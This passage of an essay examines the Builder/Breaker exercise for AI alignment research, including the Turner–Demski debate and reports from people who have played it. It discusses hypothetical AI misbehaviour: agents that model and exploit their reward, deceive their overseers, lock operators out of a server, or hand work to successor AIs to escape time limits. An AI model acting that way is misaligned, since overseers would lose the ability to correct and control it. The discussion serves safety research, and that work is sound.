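Demski finds this view a bit restrictive, though not exactly wrong, and says "it sounds like magic". Quantilizers fail Wentworth's test because they explicitly stop being safe under too much optimization. As q approaches zero, a quantilizer turns into a maximizer. But the theory provides a way to calculate how much optimization is too much. Demski therefore asks only for "sufficiently robust descriptions of the nature of the universe", good enough to use in robust plans.

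An engineer can use a beam rated for ten tons without finding a material that never breaks, but somebody has to keep the load under ten tons. Similarly, *Embedded Agency* warns that people can keep adjusting q for better performance until the system fails, possibly with no advance sign. The weaker standard is therefore enough only if the plan also explains who will keep q at a safe value.

### Terms that may have no precise meaning

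Some people doubt that there is anything precise to find. One commenter on the forum LessWrong complained about researchers who say they are worried about "goal-directed optimizers", admit they aren't sure what those are, and set out to deconfuse the term. The commenter compared this to trying to deconfuse the concept of a chair. The word "chair" is useful, but there may be no exact definition to discover.

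Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a more detailed case in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They examine a definition on which a system is goal-directed to the extent that you can predict its behavior by assuming it is optimizing for a certain goal. By this definition, a mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze is more goal-directed toward cheese than one that wanders at random. But if you take away the cheese, every route is equally good, and you can no longer tell a mouse looking for cheese from one that is just wandering.

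The mouse's goal is also unclear. It might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it would take the same route in each case. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement depends on the observer's framework for describing the system.

Looking inside the system may not avoid this. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large AI systems because the networks were very simple. Rajcic and Søgaard also say the choice of classifier might explain the result.

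Their mouse examples attack a definition directly, as Gettier's do. A player of Demski's game can reply that a plan may not need the distinctions that cause the trouble. A furniture safety standard can specify how much weight a seat must hold without settling whether a beanbag is a chair. Similarly, if a plan needs a monitor that catches an AI trying to lock its operators out of a server, the monitor's designers only have to distinguish goals that would lead the AI to do this from goals that wouldn't. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to something like this, since they accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

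Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, came to a similar view while trying to deconfuse goal-directedness. He had argued against starting from the concept's uses, but in *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* (2021) he wrote that he had been wrong. Without those uses in mind, he had gone off on tangents and could not check whether they were relevant.

One use for a definition of goal-directedness is in the argument that AIs with almost any goal will try to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Shimi says that, for that argument, a system with low goal-directedness shouldn't have such sub-goals. Another use is to replace the assumption that AIs act optimally, which no AI does on complicated tasks. The definition therefore has to cover systems that are only competent, such as an average chess player, without covering every system. If no single definition meets all these requirements,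 researchers may need two or three terms, and finding that out would clear up some of the confusion.

Shimi also holds that deconfusion can be useful before anyone has formalized a concept, though he agrees that it should be possible to write a completely deconfused concept as mathematics or a program. This is a good defense of early informal work, but it helps less at the end, when Builder needs an argument explicit enough to make the plan robust. If a word in that argument has no precise meaning, Builder has to find an argument that doesn't use it.

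## Turner's objection, and the evidence from use

The game helps only if Breaker's objections lead the players to better plans, and Alex Turner doubted that they do. In a comment under *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he complained that players treat one speculative danger after another as settled and end up exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". He thought they could by then be completely out of touch with the real problem.

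For example, suppose Breaker raises three independent dangers, each with a 30% chance of being real, and the players drop every plan that any one of these dangers would ruin. The chance that all three are real is less than 3%, so the players have almost certainly ruled out some plans needlessly. But the chance that at least one is real is about 66%, so it would be reckless to carry out a plan that is vulnerable to all three.

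The numbers are invented, but Turner draws the same distinction. Researchers who had to propose a specific scheme tomorrow should tally the probabilities, but they don't have to plan around their current uncertainty if they are judging how promising an approach is and can still gather information about it.

### The diamond example

Demski had written that any robust plan must rule out an agent that models the feedback process and pursues good feedback for its own sake. Turner's example is a simple plan that might rule out such an agent without special precautions.

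Turner considers a neural network that has already learned to predict data and imitate people, and conjectures that it would know about training in general but would not model its own training in detail. The network is then rewarded for approaching diamonds but not other objects. Training strengthens whatever internal circuits led to the reward. If the first updates strengthen a circuit that recognizes diamonds, the agent will soon earn the reward reliably, which leaves training little to correct. A circuit that tracks the reward process itself would then never develop. Turner calls this "gradient-starving" the unwanted circuit, because the gradient (the adjustment that training makes to reduce error) no longer strengthens it.

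He readily admits that this argument may be wrong, but he dislikes how people respond to the doubt. They often conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't work and start designing something extremely complicated to stop agents from modeling their feedback. He would rather they asked which training settings cause agents to model it. He suggests using interpretability tools to find the concepts behind an agent's decisions before reward training starts, and then watching which of them the training strengthens.

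Turner also questioned Demski's remark that a plan relying on wireheading is about as doomed as one relying on its absence, asking whether the two failures were equally probable. It's a good question, since two "what if" objections can both be legitimate even when one is far more likely to come true.

### Demski's replies

Demski answered that he sees the game as a search. Each objection changes the players' estimate of how promising an option is, but they can go back to that option if the others turn out worse. Builder can also answer Breaker with the kind of argument Turner had given. Demski guessed that Turner had seen people treat counterexamples as conclusive and forget to go back. He was tempted to call this a flaw in his own use of the method, and asked why the method should be biased that way.

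One plausible reason is that Breaker can state an objection in a minute, while Builder may need months of experiments to answer it. Christiano counted finding failures quickly as an advantage. But neither he nor Demski gives a rule for when to reopen an abandoned plan, so a group could follow the rules faithfully and still do what Turner describes.

Demski then suggested that Turner's whole point might be that the game focuses on arguments when experiments could resolve some of the uncertainty. If so, he said, the game already allows testing, since Builder can test any testable assumption that Breaker exposes. Turner replied that Demski had summed up most of his point.

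Turner also imagined a round in which Builder argues back. Breaker says the agent might wirehead, and Builder explains why the risk seems low. Breaker asks which training algorithm Builder has in mind, then raises a danger specific to that algorithm. Turner agreed that this would be productive. He conceded that he hadn't been separating the ideal game from how people usually play it, and that he was criticizing his own past experience of it, "as I imperfectly recall it". Most of his objection therefore applies to the practice rather than the rules, though the people he remembered presumably thought they were playing properly.

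Demski conceded that he has "a bias against empirical stuff", because he doesn't see how to generalize with high confidence from today's systems to highly capable future ones. In the post, he mentions evidence that some systems do exploit their feedback, and adds that he would worry about highly capable systems even if nobody had ever observed this. So testing may be a legal move for Builder, but on this view a good result leaves much of the worry in place, while a bad one can defeat the plan.

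Experimenting has become cheaper. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had AI models choose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks while a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. Faster experiments make Turner's alternative more attractive because researchers can resolve more doubts before they abandon a plan, but they don't help with Demski's worry about systems that don't exist yet.

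### What stayed in dispute

Demski thought Turner's conjecture about the diamond agent was reasonable for small networks. For large ones, he appealed to the lottery ticket hypothesis, roughly the idea that even before training, a large network contains small subnetworks that come close to doing the task. If the network is large enough, one subnetwork might already model the training process and aim for reward, while another might aim for diamonds. Training would then have to select the second over the first, but a reward that both earn equally would not favor either.

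He put the general problem in terms of a landscape. If you examine only the ground on your own side of a hill, you can't easily tell whether the far side resembles it. He said Turner's beliefs seemed to fit a picture in which humans, current machine learning and future systems all lie in one continuous and fairly uniform region, which he was unwilling to assume.

Turner expected the subnetwork argument to fail, though he said he didn't know enough machine learning theory to be very confident. Training moves a network in whatever direction reduces its error fastest, and he thought this would mostly favor circuits that don't model the training process, because they are simpler.

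Demski called this a crux. He would consider the problem of deceptive agents basically solved if someone had a measure of simplicity that reliably filtered out models of the training process and was compatible with the other things people want. But he doubted that the obvious measures would filter out such models. The shortest program that fits a lot of data from our universe may well contain a model of the universe, including the training process. Small circuits that perform complex tasks also have to model the world fairly deeply, because they have no room for a table of memorized answers.

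Turner replied that he was claiming something weaker. The agent might eventually model its training and even deceive people, but its first circuits would grow out of simple features, such as detectors for edges in an image, and these would shape what it learned later. He added that the subnetwork argument would apply to any loss function, even a perfect one, so if it were right, no loss function would be safe. He thought Demski did not believe this. But Demski had already said that he expected to need loss functions that depend on the network's internals and not only on its outputs.

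They also disagreed about whether an agent that wants both diamonds and reward would be safe. Turner thought it could be, since an agent can value several things. Demski answered with an example about an agent that is unsure which of two scoring rules is right:

| | Score under rule 1 | Score under rule 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome A | 1 | 2 |
| Outcome B | 2 | 1 |

Suppose an agent gives rule 1 a probability of 51%. Outcome B then has an expected score of 1.51 and outcome A has 1.49, so an agent that maximizes its expected score picks B every time, even though rule 2 is almost as likely. An agent that instead struck a bargain between the rules would toss a coin, giving each rule an average score of 1.5. Demski wanted the second kind of agent but saw no reason to think that training produces it by default. Turner's reason for expecting it was that an agent's various drives would jointly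 oppose any plan that served only one of them.

The exchange between Turner and Demski works well as a round of the game, though neither described it as one. Turner proposed a plan with an argument, Demski attacked an assumption, and after a few replies much of the disagreement depended on what "simple" means. The next step in Demski's exercise would be to look for a definition of simplicity under which Turner's argument holds. So here the game did lead to a concept that needs work, even though they never agreed about the plan.

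### Reports from people who have played

In June 2023 Lauro Langosco, an AI safety researcher, published a post describing an exercise with a builder phase and a breaker phase. He had already run an earlier version as a workshop. He took the two names from the ELK report, and discovered only after writing the post that Demski had described "basically the same exercise". Unlike Demski, Langosco meant the exercise to help researchers develop good judgment. Scientists usually do this by trying things and seeing what works, but researchers can't do that with a technology that doesn't exist yet. Langosco considers the exercise the best substitute he knows.

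In the builder phase, you write down a plausible story of how people might avoid an existential catastrophe from AI. In the breaker phase, you take the part that seems weakest, fill in the details and look for one or two flaws that break the plan. He warns against listing flaws you think far-fetched. Then you repair the plan and repeat. Once a plan seems to have to jump through "37 hoops" to have any chance, he says, it's probably time to scrap it and start again.

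These rules deal with part of Turner's complaint. Players who ignore far-fetched flaws will abandon fewer plans for bad reasons, and the rule about hoops stops them from patching a contorted plan forever. But under that rule, they then start on a new plan, when it might be better to return to a simple one they dropped several rounds earlier.

Langosco's worked example is a plan to build an "oracle", an AI that only makes predictions. The premise is that an oracle is safe because it has no agency, and so no reason to act against people. Breaker objects that a rival laboratory might build a dangerous AI with agency six months later, and the oracle would do nothing to prevent it. Builder responds by using the oracle to predict which research programs would be catastrophic and what would persuade people to stop them.

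Nobody in the example asks what "agency" means, although the whole case for safety depends on it. The repair makes the question more pressing, because an AI that works out how to persuade a rival laboratory is doing something much closer to acting in the world. Langosco was somewhat dissatisfied with the example because the flaw was too obvious, and one short illustration is weak evidence about a full workshop. But it shows that people can play the game correctly and improve the plan without examining its most confused term.

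The game recorded in *Alignment Game Tree*, an undated and unsigned document, went differently. One plan is to limit an AI to tasks that take five minutes. Breaker points out that the AI could hand the work to another five-minute AI, and so on in an endless chain. Builder proposes banning successors, and the players note that this would require a rigorous specification of "successor". Builder then suggests an AI that truly values finishing within five minutes. Breaker answers that defining this might be as hard as aligning the AI.

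Breaker attacked the argument for safety here but the plan's usefulness in the oracle example, which probably explains why only one of the two led to calls for definitions. But the players of the five-minute game didn't attempt the definitions either. Their discussion of another plan, an energy penalty, ends with someone asking how to operationalize it.

A comment on Langosco's exercise quotes a smaller game from Nate Soares. One player describes how an AI would depart from the intended behavior once people start using it. The other describes a training situation that would already have corrected such an AI, and the first player must then find a subtler departure. The first player wins if the second has to invent exotic and unlikely training data. The second wins if the first has to suppose that the AI learned "unnatural concepts", or if the departure comes so late that the AI has already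 been used to end the danger. Breaker, the first player, can therefore lose by being too far-fetched, a rule Turner would probably approve of. But the players can't always tell who has won without knowing what makes a concept unnatural.

Other people have taught or recommended the game. MATS, a program that trains new alignment researchers, listed "applying builder/breaker methodology" as part of its curriculum in 2023, and its job advertisements in 2023 and 2024 linked to Demski's post. Langosco also heard that John Wentworth runs a similar exercise. Akash, the ELK contestant who wanted ARC to rank proposals by probability, wrote that most of the report's value for him came from seeing the method in action.

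The strongest recommendation comes from Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. He tells newcomers to play Builder/Breaker five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. He wants them to break five proposals, do something else, then invent one or two more and break those too. He also wants them to work mainly on full proposals, because otherwise they won't learn about "shell games", presumably plans that keep moving the hard part of the problem from one component to another so that each looks manageable by itself.

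Benson-Tilsen also recommends playing in reverse. After a plan fails, you propose a sweeping lesson, such as that no plan can work without a certain feature, and then look for counterexamples to it. This answers Turner's complaint well because it gives the players a reason to question their self-imposed restrictions.

All of this evidence is testimony, mostly from people who already liked the method. None of it compares people who played the game with similar people who spent the time on something else. Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on alignment for about a decade and mentored others with what he calls "unknown success", says he gives his advice without evidence or justification. The game's inclusion in the MATS curriculum shows that the organizers thought it worth teaching, but not what anyone learned from it.

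### Judging proposals and judging objections

There is better evidence on the related question of how well people can judge safety research at all. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, when coin flips would give 50%. After the discussions, they agreed 49% of the time. But among preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about, agreement between pairs rose from 59% to 68%. So talking helped people recognize which of their judgments to trust, but it didn't bring the pairs closer together overall.

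Researchers disagreed most often (23% of disagreements) because they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalize or how future AIs would behave. Turner and Demski also got stuck on differing expectations. Another 17% of disagreements came from misreadings of the proposal, which are easy to fix in conversation.

Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals on which a confident researcher saw a clear difference. Other researchers agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most models were close to chance. One commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers' judgments nor Fable's were well considered, because the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable had done little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

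The test doesn't ask anyone to find a counterexample, and its proposals are for experiments rather than complete safety plans. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), by Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, comes closer to measuring Breaker's skill. The largest part of the index uses 1,461 objections to 560 short arguments. Experts rated each objection on several scales, including how central its target is to the argument and how much damage it does. Together, these two ratings are close to what Demski means by striking at the heart of a proposal.

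One example in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), an earlier account of the same data, shows how hard this can be. The argument tries to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts rated this objection at or near zero, because the premise only reports what someone believes, but Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9 out of 1. Another objection is that the second premise contains the hidden "ought", since it implies that people should do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they should. The experts rated that objection close to 1.

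By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, with 73.6 points against an estimated ceiling of about 91, but it was near chance on *TASTE*. The two scores aren't directly comparable, and the index also includes tests of consistency and decision theory. Still, the contrast fits a view that Cooper and colleagues state at the outset, that people can judge a particular argument more easily than an overall conclusion. If that's right, it supports the game, because the players judge one objection at a time.

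The index covers only objections that somebody else has supplied, while Breaker has to think of them. Cooper and colleagues have a method for scoring objections that models invent and hope to add it to the index.
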